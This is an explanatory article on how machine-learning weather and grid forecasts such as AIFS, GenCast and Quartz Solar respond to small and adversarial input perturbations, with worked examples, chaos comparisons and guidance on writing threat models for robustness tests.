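# Robustness of machine learning forecasts to small and adversarial changes in their inputs

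## Forecasting models and small changes to their inputs

A forecasting model uses recent measurements to estimate something in the future, such as tomorrow's wind or the electricity a country will use at six o'clock. Some models are based on known laws. Numerical weather prediction, for example, simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Developers of a machine learning model instead adjust a very large number of internal values, called parameters, until the model reproduces past records well, and then apply it to today's measurements.

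A forecasting model is robust if its output stays about as accurate when its inputs are slightly wrong. Inputs always contain small errors because sensors drift, messages arrive late and satellite readings contain noise. These errors usually reduce accuracy only a little. But a learned model can respond strongly to one small change and hardly at all to another of the same size, and a person who searches for the harmful changes can sometimes find them. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) found such changes for GenCast, a global weather model from Google. In a laboratory demonstration on their own copy of the model, they altered less than 0.1% of the measurements and made it predict hurricanes and heat waves that did not exist.

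### From the sensor to the decision

The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a learned model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is a good example of the usual steps from observations to forecast. Satellites supply about 90% of the data, and aircraft, ships, buoys, balloons and land stations supply the rest. Quality checks then remove readings that look wrong. About 60 million quality-controlled observations go into the starting state of a forecast (ECMWF, 2025).

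Few of those readings fall on a weather model's grid points. Data assimilation combines the observations with a short earlier forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, which meteorologists call the analysis. As Imgrund and colleagues describe it, the software starts from a first guess at each grid point and adjusts it repeatedly to reduce its mismatch with the observations and with the short forecast. The two mismatches are weighted by the expected noise in the observations and the forecast.

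In an invented example for a single grid point, the short forecast gives 10.0 °C and a nearby thermometer reads 12.0 °C, but the thermometer's error variance is three times the forecast's. The best weighted average therefore gives the thermometer a quarter of the weight, and the analysis is 10.5 °C. A thermometer error of +0.4 °C raises the analysis by only 0.1 °C.

It matters where in the forecasting chain an error enters. Imgrund and colleagues let a hypothetical attacker alter the analysis, the gridded data that goes into the model. To account for the earlier steps, they assumed that the alterations had to average out to zero and stay within the expected noise, because someone who controls one satellite cannot override all the other sources. Their experiment therefore measures how the model responds to an altered analysis, but not how hard it would be to get the same alteration through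 a real assimilation system.

Every six hours, ECMWF feeds a new analysis to AIFS. The model predicts the state of the atmosphere one step ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. The standard term for this is autoregressive, which Lang and Magnusson (2025) use in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. An error in the analysis enters at the first step and carries over into every later one.

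The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's electricity grid, uses a machine learning solar forecast called Quartz Solar to help decide how much reserve capacity to buy (pv magazine, *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs*, 2025). If the forecast is too high, NESO may hold too little reserve when clouds arrive.

Unlike AIFS, Quartz Solar has no data assimilation step between its data feeds and its model. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) lists the feeds as weather forecasts from the UK Met Office, satellite images, and live output from solar panels and from regional points on the grid. Software aligns these in time and passes them to the model. A later version added ECMWF data. An error at a weather centre can therefore reach the electricity forecast, and the control room may not be able to see where it came from.

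Some weather models are also beginning to skip the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes moving AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), which forecasts directly from observations, into real time. A wrong reading would reach such a model without the damping described in the thermometer example.

### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF began running AIFS operationally on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The first version produced one forecast at a time. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to cover the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025).

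In December 2025, the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, announced three operational forecasting systems that use machine learning (NOAA, 2025). AIGFS makes a single forecast, AIGEFS makes an ensemble of 31, and HGEFS combines those 31 with 31 from a physics-based model. NOAA built the systems on Google DeepMind's GraphCast model, which it trained further on its own analyses. A 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that its physics-based counterpart needs. The German and Canadian weather services also run machine learning models.

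The US and UK national weather services still use older forecasting methods. A National Weather Service spokesperson told The Guardian in 2026 that the new models are "an addition to our stable of weather models, not a replacement". The UK Met Office still bases its forecasts and severe weather warnings on physics, according to its *Exploring future forecasting*, and is assessing Google's WeatherNext 3 only in experiments.

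Electricity companies began using machine learning forecasts much earlier. Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, told an industry workshop that ISO New England, a grid operator in the north-eastern United States, has used neural networks for more than 20 years to forecast demand up to seven days ahead. Quartz Solar is newer. Its developer, the non-profit Open Climate Fix, announced in November 2025 that it was in use in NESO's control room. During development, the project cut the average error for forecasts up to two hours ahead to 233 megawatts, from 650 megawatts with the model NESO had in 2021. This comparison does not show whether Quartz Solar is more accurate than today's best alternatives.

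Some of these models depend closely on the details of their inputs, as ECMWF has already seen. In May 2026 it upgraded the IFS, which also produces the analysis that AIFS starts from, and changed the treatment of sea ice and of the exchange between ocean and atmosphere. Before the upgrade, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, ran several learned models on two months of the new analysis. Physics-based forecasts improved with the upgrade. Among the learned models, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as before, while GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the version of AIFS then in use became less accurate. Those three had all been fine-tuned. This final round of training improves forecasts but makes a model depend more on the analysis it learned from.

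Part of the drop could have come from the scoring method, since the team also scored the upper-air forecasts against the new analysis. Surface forecasts, scored against weather stations, showed a similar but noisier pattern. ECMWF stopped running the outside models in real time and retrained AIFS with five months of the new data. Even after the retraining, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, found that errors in Arctic near-surface temperature were up to 30% larger than before when measured against the analysis. Some forecasts had become worse after the inputs improved, without any mistake or attack.

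### The basic terms, with three numbers

In a hypothetical example, a wind farm's instrument has recorded wind speeds of 10, 12 and 13 metres per second over the last three hours. A toy model forecasts the next hour by taking the latest reading and adding half of the rise since the first: 13 + (13 − 10)/2 = 14.5. The true value is 14.0, so the clean error, meaning the error on unaltered inputs, is 0.5.

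A perturbation is a change to a model's input values that is small compared with their normal variation. Here it consists of three numbers, one for each reading, and is usually written δ (delta).

An ordinary fault is an unplanned input error, such as a drifting sensor, a missing value or a delayed feed. Suppose the instrument reads 0.4 too high throughout, so that δ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). With inputs of 10.4, 12.4 and 13.4, the model forecasts 14.9, and its error grows from 0.5 to 0.9.

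An adversarial perturbation is chosen by optimisation to do the most damage to the output. The toy model adds half of the rise, so an adversary can push its forecast up by lowering the first reading and raising the last, with δ = (−0.4, 0, 0.4). The model then receives 9.6, 12 and 13.4 and forecasts 15.3, an error of 1.3. No reading has moved further than it did under the sensor fault, but the forecast has moved by 0.8 instead of 0.4.

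The literature mostly uses two measures of a perturbation's size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, ignoring its sign. It equals 0.4 for both perturbations above. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is √(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16), about 0.69, for the sensor fault and √(0.16 + 0 + 0.16), about 0.57, for the adversarial perturbation. The adversarial perturbation is therefore smaller by the L2 norm, although it is more harmful. Both norms require inputs on a common scale. If an input mixes temperatures with pressures, testers first have to divide each variable by its typical variation or limit the change to each one separately, as Imgrund and colleagues did.

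The worst perturbation was easy to find here because the formula was known. A tester who has the model's parameters has white-box access. With black-box access, the tester sees only the outputs and has to experiment by changing the inputs. In the toy model, raising the first wind speed by 0.1 lowers the forecast by 0.05, raising the second does nothing, and raising the third by 0.1 raises the forecast by 0.15. These three trials are enough to reconstruct the model. The same approach would be far too slow for a global weather grid, which holds millions of values.

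In weather forecasting, it is fair to assume that an attacker has white-box access, because developers generally publish their leading models. ECMWF, for example, offers AIFS version 2 for download.

### Worst-case error

These pieces fit into one formula, on which most of the research rests:

worst-case error = max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

In this formula, x is the true input (here the three wind speeds), f is the model, and f(x + δ) is the forecast from the altered input. The value that actually occurs is y. The loss can be any penalty computed from the forecast and the outcome; in the example it is the absolute difference between them. The perturbation is δ, and ‖δ‖ is its size under the tester's chosen norm. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest size allowed, and "max" means the highest loss that any permitted δ can cause.

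With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the toy model's worst-case error is 1.3, as found above. With an L2 budget of 0.4, it falls to about 1.1, because the budget limits the combined change to all the readings instead of the change to each one. A worst-case error is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

Nobody can usually compute the maximum exactly for a large neural network. Testers instead run an attack, a procedure that searches for an adversarial perturbation, and report the attacked error it reaches. The true worst case may be higher, so a weak search can make a fragile model look robust.

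### The discovery in image classifiers

Much of this framework comes from work on images. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues studied networks that classify photographs. They used optimisation to look for the smallest change to the pixels that would make a network give a wrong label. The changes they found were too small for a person to see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different photographs. Researchers now call this transfer, and it lets an attacker prepare a perturbation on one model and use it against another.

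A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy introduced a much faster method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They calculated whether raising each pixel's value would increase the loss, then moved every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increased it. In their best-known example, a network first labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The harmful wind readings above were made the same way, by moving each reading up or down by 0.4, whichever made the forecast worse.

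### What changes when the output is a forecast

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, but forecast errors vary in size, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as damage. An error of 0.8 metres per second may be trivial to one user and expensive to another. Many systems also output a distribution instead of a single number, as the AIFS ensemble does with its 51 forecasts. An attack could narrow the spread of such an ensemble without changing its average. A grid operator who set reserves from the range would then buy too little, even though the central forecast looked normal.

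A person can see the correct label, y, for the panda image at once, but y for a ten-day forecast is not known until ten days later. A tester working on past data already has the outcomes, but an attacker acting on live data has to aim for something else, such as a chosen false forecast. Imgrund and colleagues give the example of maximising the lowest wind speed in a box around London. The delay also prevents the operator from scoring a suspicious forecast on the day it is issued.

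Successive forecasts also share inputs. In the wind farm example, the reading of 13 is the latest value in this hour's window, the middle value in the next and the first value in the one after that. If an opponent adds 0.4 to it, this hour's forecast rises by 0.6, the next does not change, and the third falls by 0.2. GenCast uses the two most recent states of the atmosphere, so each state is an input to two forecasts. A test that picks a new perturbation for every window can overstate the danger, because it gives the same recorded measurement several different values, which an opponent who tampers with it once, at the source, could not do.

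The hardest difference between forecasting and image classification is that some real systems are themselves sensitive to their starting state. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used three simple equations for a moving fluid to show that two almost identical starting points can lead to completely different outcomes. The atmosphere behaves similarly, so for more than thirty years ECMWF has run many forecasts with slight variations. A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after a few pixels change, but two states of the atmosphere that no instrument could tell apart may develop into different weather.

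The formula for worst-case error does not account for this, because it keeps y fixed. Even a perfect model of the atmosphere would have a large worst-case error at long range, so a large response to a small perturbation does not by itself prove a defect. The tester needs to know how fast the same difference would grow in the real atmosphere, which a physics-based model can estimate. Suppose small temperature differences double every two days, so that a difference of 0.1 °C grows to 3.2 °C in ten days. A learned model that turns 0.1 °C into about 3 °C over that time is responding as the atmosphere would, while a difference of 20 °C would be far too large.

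## Why a small input change can alter a learned forecast

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a learned model can respond strongly to a small input change. Some concern the number of inputs or the patterns the model learns in training, and another applies only to models that run on their own output. In weather forecasting, the strong response may also be correct, because the atmosphere itself may be that sensitive.

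### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each standardised so that its normal variation (its standard deviation) is 1. The model multiplies each input by either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the inputs vary independently, the output also has a standard deviation of 1, because √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.

If every input shifts by 0.02, or 2% of its standard deviation, each shift moves the output up or down by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If the shifts have random signs, most of these contributions cancel, and the typical total is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. If every shift has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels, and the total is 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0, or two standard deviations of the output.

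The worst choice of signs for the input changes alters the output √10,000 = 100 times as much as random signs typically do. For n inputs of equal weight, the ratio is √n. The two perturbations have the same L-infinity norm (0.02) and the same L2 norm (2.0), and differ only in their pattern of signs. Random signs would practically never produce the harmful pattern, and even an output change of 1.0, half the maximum, is 50 times their typical result. A tester could therefore add random noise a million times and conclude that the model was very stable.

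*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the paper with the panda example, proposed this arithmetic as the reason adversarial perturbations exist. Small changes can add up whenever a model has many inputs, so even simple linear models are vulnerable. Earlier explanations had attributed the problem to the complicated, nonlinear behaviour of neural networks. Exposure therefore varies with the number of inputs. For a linear demand model that reads the last 24 hourly loads, the ratio is at most √24, about 5. Pangu-Weather, Huawei's global model, takes in 69 variables at about a million grid points, and a linear model with that many inputs and equal weights would have a ratio of about 8,500.

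In a deep network the sum is only approximate. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they act as one linear model within a small region of inputs and as a different one in the next region. If the linear explanation held exactly, an input and its attacked version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in the trained networks it tested, the two inputs lay in different regions, and the path towards the attacked input crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. Attacks built on the linear approximation still work well, but the approximation does not fully describe how the network's output changes between the two inputs.

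### Patterns that predict well but break easily

The linear example did not explain why training produces weights that an attack can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Data contain what they call non-robust features, patterns that predict the answer very well but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Training for accuracy alone favours these features because using them lowers the error on ordinary data.

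As an invented example of such a pattern, suppose a wind model adds 10 metres per second for every hectopascal (hPa) of pressure difference between two neighbouring barometers. If they read 1012.0 and 1012.1 hPa, the model adds 1.0 metre per second. Raising the lower reading by 0.05 hPa and reducing the higher one by the same amount removes this contribution entirely. Both changes are tiny compared with the normal variation in air pressure at one place, which is around 10 hPa. Pressure differences do drive wind, so deleting the pattern would make the model worse on ordinary days.

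To test their idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly until an ordinary network misclassified them. If the network now classified a photograph of a dog as a cat, for example, they added it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on this set classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance, so the small alterations must have contained real information about cats.

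They built two versions of this set, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) compares. In one, the new labels were random, so only the fragile patterns could predict them. In the other, every dog received the same wrong label, so the visible dog shape consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network learned the fragile patterns even in this second version. This could also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar data would depend on the same patterns.

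In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran showed that this explanation does not cover every case. He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a network trained on the resulting pictures learned almost nothing that worked on ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of parameters. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) objects instead that many fragile patterns are entangled with the ones people recognise and are less alien than they first appear. The barometer difference would be one such fragile pattern.

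The disagreement matters in practice for forecasting. If a weakness comes from a useful pattern in the data, other models trained on the same archive will probably share it, and removing it will reduce accuracy somewhat. If it is a blind spot of one model, a second model may well be unaffected. Testing the perturbation on another model therefore gives some evidence of which kind of weakness it exploits. However, the experiments all used classifiers, and useful patterns and blind spots may occur in different proportions in forecasting models.

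### Robustness needs more data

A model may also depend on fragile patterns because it had too few examples to find better ones. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied this with an artificial two-class problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each of the d inputs averages +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite in the other, with random noise added. They proved that, at a suitable noise level, one labelled example is enough to build an accurate classifier, but any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d to build one that withstands changes of up to a fixed size in every input.

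In an invented example, a classifier has 10,000 inputs with a noise standard deviation of 5 and uses one labelled example directly as its weights. On a new case, the score averages 10,000 on the correct side with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average magnitude of about 4 where 1 would be enough. An attacker who moves every input by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise standard deviation, can therefore lower the score by about 10,200, which is more than its average value. If the weights are instead the average of 25 examples, most of the noise cancels, their average magnitude falls to about 1.2, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 2,900.

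One training example was enough for ordinary use because the errors in the learned weights cancelled each other. The attack changed the input so that these errors added up. More training data makes the forecast more robust by making each weight more accurate.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that most learned weather models train on about 40 years of reanalysis. A reanalysis is a record of past weather that a forecasting centre produces by running one data assimilation system over old observations, and the usual one is ECMWF's ERA5. Forecasters cannot create more past weather to train on. Schmidt's theorem shows that a model can need far more data to be robust than to be accurate on past data, though it concerns a much simpler problem and does not give the number of years that would be enough.

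### A preference for smooth patterns

Neural networks tend to fit slow, large-scale variations before fast, fine ones, which researchers call spectral bias or low-frequency bias. The usual training losses also favour smooth forecasts. If a forecast puts a sharp storm slightly too far east, squared error penalises it both where the storm should be and where the forecast put it, so a blurred storm scores better.

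This affects operational forecasts. *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) examined AIFS forecasts of two Atlantic storms, Amy and Eowyn. The model predicted the storms' tracks and the large-scale shape of their fronts well, but it smoothed out sharp gradients and local wind peaks, so it underestimated the most extreme winds. Training for ensemble forecasts reduced the problem but did not remove it.

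A model that discards fine detail should be fairly insensitive to fine-grained errors in its inputs, but broad, coordinated changes can still alter its forecast. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, used optimised perturbations to control the tracks of tropical cyclones in GraphCast, but the attacked forecasts were even blurrier than usual and had unrealistic gradients of temperature and wind.

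Low-frequency bias may help determine which perturbations work, but it cannot be the whole cause of fragility. Imgrund and colleagues successfully attacked GenCast, which has little of this bias according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues.

### Growth when a model runs on its own output

In an autoregressive model such as AIFS or GraphCast, a modest change in how much each step amplifies an input difference has a very large effect over a long forecast. Suppose the difference grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. After ten steps it has grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a temperature difference of 0.1 °C has become 5.8 °C. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.035 °C. Growth levels off once the two forecasts are no more alike than the weather on two unrelated days.

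Many electricity models forecast all 24 hours of tomorrow's demand in one pass. They do not use their own forecasts as inputs, so feedback cannot explain why a small input change sometimes produces a large change in the forecast.

Weather errors grow for two different reasons, which *HealDA* (2026), a paper on learned data assimilation, separates. In simplified form:

error after time t ≈ |δx₀| × e^((λ + δλ)t)

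Here δx₀ is the error in the starting state, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which the atmosphere amplifies small differences. The term δλ is the amount the model adds to that rate, which is positive when faults in the model speed up the growth and negative when the model smooths differences away. A negative δλ can improve the accuracy of a single forecast, but it also makes that forecast resemble the average of an ensemble. Perturbing a learned model and measuring the growth gives only the sum, λ + δλ.

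### Testing for chaos or a model fault

A physics-based model can supply a separate estimate of λ if the tester starts it from the same perturbed state:

1. Run the learned model from the original analysis and from the perturbed one, and subtract one forecast from the other.
2. Do the same with the physics-based model.
3. Compare the two differences at each lead time, in both size and location.

A much larger response in the learned model points to a fault, as in the earlier temperature example, but a much smaller one is also a fault because it makes the model's forecasts look more certain than they should.

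*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports this last pattern. The paper's "butterfly effect" is stronger than ordinary sensitivity to small errors. In physics-based simulations, smaller initial errors grow faster at first, especially in storm clouds. Even nearly perfect observations could therefore not extend forecasts beyond a fixed limit, which most estimates put at about two weeks.

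They compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a German physics-based model, starting both from ECMWF's analysis for 26 June 2021. They added perturbations to this analysis that represent ECMWF's uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, first at full size and then at 0.1% of that size. They then tracked the variance of the winds at 300 hPa, roughly 9 km up, for three days.

With full-size input changes, the two models broadly agreed. After the first day, the variance grew at a rate of 2.2 per day in Pangu-Weather and 1.7 in ICON. Pangu-Weather smoothed away some of the differences on the first day, so it ended with about half of ICON's variance. Maps of where the forecasts differed were also fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.56.

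The tiny perturbations gave a very different result. In ICON the variance grew rapidly within hours, and its growth took about two days to slow to the normal rate. In Pangu-Weather the variance only tripled in three days and ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Because variance is a squared quantity, this means the wind differences were about 300 times too small. They were also in the wrong places, with a correlation of about 0.05.

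The experiment covers a single starting date, and ICON is only a model. ICON's most detailed runs, on a 2.5 km grid, took 1.3 million processor-core hours, compared with 16 for each Pangu-Weather experiment. A 20 km version took only 2,900 hours and showed the same rapid early growth, though it ended with about a quarter of the variance. For many purposes, the coarser version would be enough to expose a model fault.

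### Newer work on the missing butterfly effect

In 2026 Selz and Craig extended their comparison to six learned models. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* reports that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Aurora is much larger than Pangu-Weather but behaved similarly. Tiny perturbations grew quickly in GraphCast, which at first made it appear to do better, but the resulting differences came mainly from numerical noise. They did not follow the areas of rain, whereas in ICON they did.

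The likely source was rounding error on graphics processors. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the rapid growth in their forecast differences disappeared, and GraphCast's spread fell by a factor of about five. Anyone who tests with very small perturbations should therefore run the unperturbed forecast twice, and if possible on a second type of processor, to check whether the hardware is causing some of the measured sensitivity.

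*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models designed to produce ensembles, in forecasts again starting from 26 June 2021. In all four, the differences spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. The clearest failure was in the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components. At scales of about 400 km, it began with less than a tenth of the variance of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and did not catch up. The other three began close to the maximum variance at that scale, so they had little room to show rapid growth even if capable of it.

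Researchers disagree about why learned models don't reproduce the growth of tiny perturbations. Selz and Craig attribute it to errors in the analyses that the models train on. These errors are about a thousand times larger than the perturbations, so the training data never show how such small differences grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to the coarseness of the data, which leave out the small, fast processes that amplify errors.

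Their main evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a simplified set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different parts of its output. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long time steps, gave good forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step developed rapid error growth similar to the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. These data contained no observation errors, which suggests that the failure can occur without errors in the analyses.

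The team found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the rapid growth. The 1-hour version showed something similar to that growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the 1-hour version runs 24 times for every simulated day and has more chances to accumulate its own errors. The fastest growth in the 1-hour version also did not always occur where it was raining, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this growth is the real butterfly effect.

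Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts. Uncertainty about the starting state is currently large enough that ordinary error growth dominates, and the learned models reproduce that growth fairly well. They estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if the uncertainty fell to about 10% of its present level, although it may already matter in some situations, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America. An ordinary input fault about as large as the normal analysis error should therefore grow roughly as it would in the atmosphere, at least on average. This comparison does not cover perturbations chosen to exploit a particular model.

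### When the perturbation is optimised

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used the kind of search behind an adversarial attack to improve forecasts rather than worsen them. Using past weather, they adjusted GraphCast's starting state to reduce the forecast's error. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the average error after ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. Small changes to the input can evidently make this model's forecasts much better as well as much worse.

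Much of the benefit was specific to GraphCast, since the adjustments improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts by at most 21%, on the fourth day. Adjustments that only corrected errors in the analysis should have helped other models about as much, so these were partly compensating for GraphCast's own errors.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) looked for a way to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. They first left the starting state alone and fitted a small correction to GraphCast's parameters for each forecast. A correction with only about 0.25% as many parameters as the model reduced the ten-day error by about as much as adjusting the starting state had. A better forecast therefore does not show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

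Vonich and Hakim then kept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This rule changed the error reduction from 79% to 31% in GraphCast and from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. It filtered out much of what was specific to GraphCast, but it cannot filter out errors that both models share. Both learned from ERA5, so a physics-based model is still the stronger check. Vonich and Hakim also now doubt their earlier conclusion that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days, because some of the improvement may come from overfitting to individual forecasts.

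### Why a model can remove noise and still be vulnerable

Some learned models remove random noise very well. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) describes a severe test that used random noise as large as each variable's normal variation. Aurora and SFNO (the type of network used in the second version of FourCastNet) largely removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but drifted into unrealistic states, and the noise badly disturbed AIFS and GraphCast.

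A model that passes such a test may still be sensitive to an optimised perturbation, because it can shrink most changes and amplify a few. For example, suppose a model's state can change in 10,000 independent directions. At each step, differences in ten of these directions grow by a factor of 1.5, and differences in all the others halve. A random perturbation with an L2 size of 1 spreads evenly over all the directions, so the part in the ten growing ones has a size of only about 0.03. The total size falls to 0.16 after three steps, and the model seems to be removing the noise. By the tenth step the total has risen to 1.8, nearly all of it in the growing directions. An optimised perturbation of the same initial size lies entirely in those directions and reaches 58.

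Singular vectors are the perturbations that grow most over a chosen period, and meteorologists have long used them to build ensembles. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) adapts the method to Pangu-Weather, which also damps noise. Selz and Craig think that most learned models reproduce the atmosphere's fastest-growing large-scale patterns. An optimiser searching such a model may therefore find real atmospheric instabilities as well as the model's faults, so the tester still has to run the physics-based comparison to tell them apart.

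Damping also affects what an optimised perturbation looks like. In their later experiments, Vonich and Hakim found that fine-grained noise could build up in the optimised starting states. GraphCast removes this noise in its first step, so the noise hardly affects the forecast error and the optimisation does little to eliminate it. They added a penalty for roughness to prevent the noise. Without such a penalty, the most visible part of a perturbation may contribute almost nothing to the damage to the forecast.

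## Deciding which inputs could change and by how much

The tester must choose which loss to maximise and which changes δ to permit in the formula for worst-case error. Both choices depend on the threat model, a statement of what an opponent wants, knows and can change. If the threat model is poor, even an excellent search will either measure damage that no opponent could cause or miss damage that is possible.

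### Writing the threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for such statements. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with the training data or the model before it goes into use. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs that the finished model receives at run time. Evasion is the subject here, although the two can overlap. For example, if someone had falsified readings during the five months whose data ECMWF used to retrain AIFS, the false values would have ended up in the training set.

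The opponent's goal determines which loss a test should maximise. An opponent may want to raise a forecast, lower it, hide a real event or invent a false one. Suppose a weather service issues a heat warning when it forecasts 35 °C or more, and its forecast for one city is 36.5 °C. An opponent who wants to prevent the warning has to lower that forecast by slightly more than 1.5 °C, and gains nothing by lowering it further. A test that maximises the average error over the whole country would probably miss this attack.

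An attacker's motive for altering a weather forecast's inputs may be financial. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper written for an ECMWF project, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) point out that expected weather affects prices in energy, agriculture and commodities trading. They add that such attacks would take substantial expertise and that nobody had observed one in an operational system.

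A white-box test assumes the worst case, in which the opponent has full knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues call anything between full knowledge and none "gray-box". For example, an opponent who had GraphCast's parameters, but not those of the version that NOAA trained further, would have gray-box access to NOAA's model.

To decide which inputs an attacker could change, the tester can list each data feed and who could alter it. Someone who owned a few of the solar panels that report to Quartz Solar could falsify those panels' output, but not the Met Office's weather forecast. Imgrund and colleagues note that a satellite's operator could falsify its data. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 cyberattack on NOAA that temporarily disrupted its satellite images. That attack is evidence that intruders can reach a weather agency's systems, but interrupting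 a feed is much easier than falsifying it unnoticed.

The threat model should also state how long the change has to last. One false forecast may be enough to win a bet on tomorrow's temperature, but keeping a wind farm's forecasts too high for a week means altering readings all week, which gives the operator more chances to notice.

In a hypothetical threat model for a wind farm, a trader wants the farm's forecast for 18:00 on one day to be at least 10% too low. The trader knows the model's design but not its parameters, and can alter the hourly readings of two of the farm's 40 wind sensors from noon to 16:00. The tester would therefore attack only that forecast, compute the perturbation on a substitute model, and change only those ten readings.

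Real attackers may not optimise their changes to the inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images. A forecaster's threat model should therefore also include crude changes, such as resending yesterday's readings.

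### Choosing the perturbation budget

The simplest budget sets the same limit on how much each input can change. If the inputs are not on a common scale, a limit of 0.5 allows a believable half-degree change in temperature, but it also allows humidity, measured in kilograms of water vapour per kilogram of air, to reach values that never occur in the atmosphere.

Standardising the inputs solves the problem of units but doesn't account for how accurate each sensor is. If the temperature at a site has a standard deviation of 8 °C, a limit of 0.1 standard deviations allows a change of 0.8 °C. That is far too large for a thermometer accurate to 0.2 °C, but it may be smaller than the everyday errors of a poor sensor. Some researchers instead limit the change to a percentage of each value, but the result again depends on the unit. Ten percent of 27 °C is 2.7 °C, but the same temperature is about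 300 kelvin, and 10% of that allows a change of 30 °C.

Limits scaled to each sensor's error avoid these problems, and an altered reading within them is unlikely to fail a quality check. But they still allow coordinated errors across thousands of sensors, and they exclude the large errors that someone in full control of a single instrument could introduce.

Imgrund and colleagues limited the standard deviation of each variable's changes across the grid, which restricts the typical change but not the largest one. On a grid of 10,000 points with a limit of 0.1 °C, one point could change by almost 10 °C if the others hardly changed, because 10²/10,000 = 0.1². They also required the changes to average zero, which was meant to be cautious but excludes a calibration fault that makes one satellite read slightly warm everywhere.

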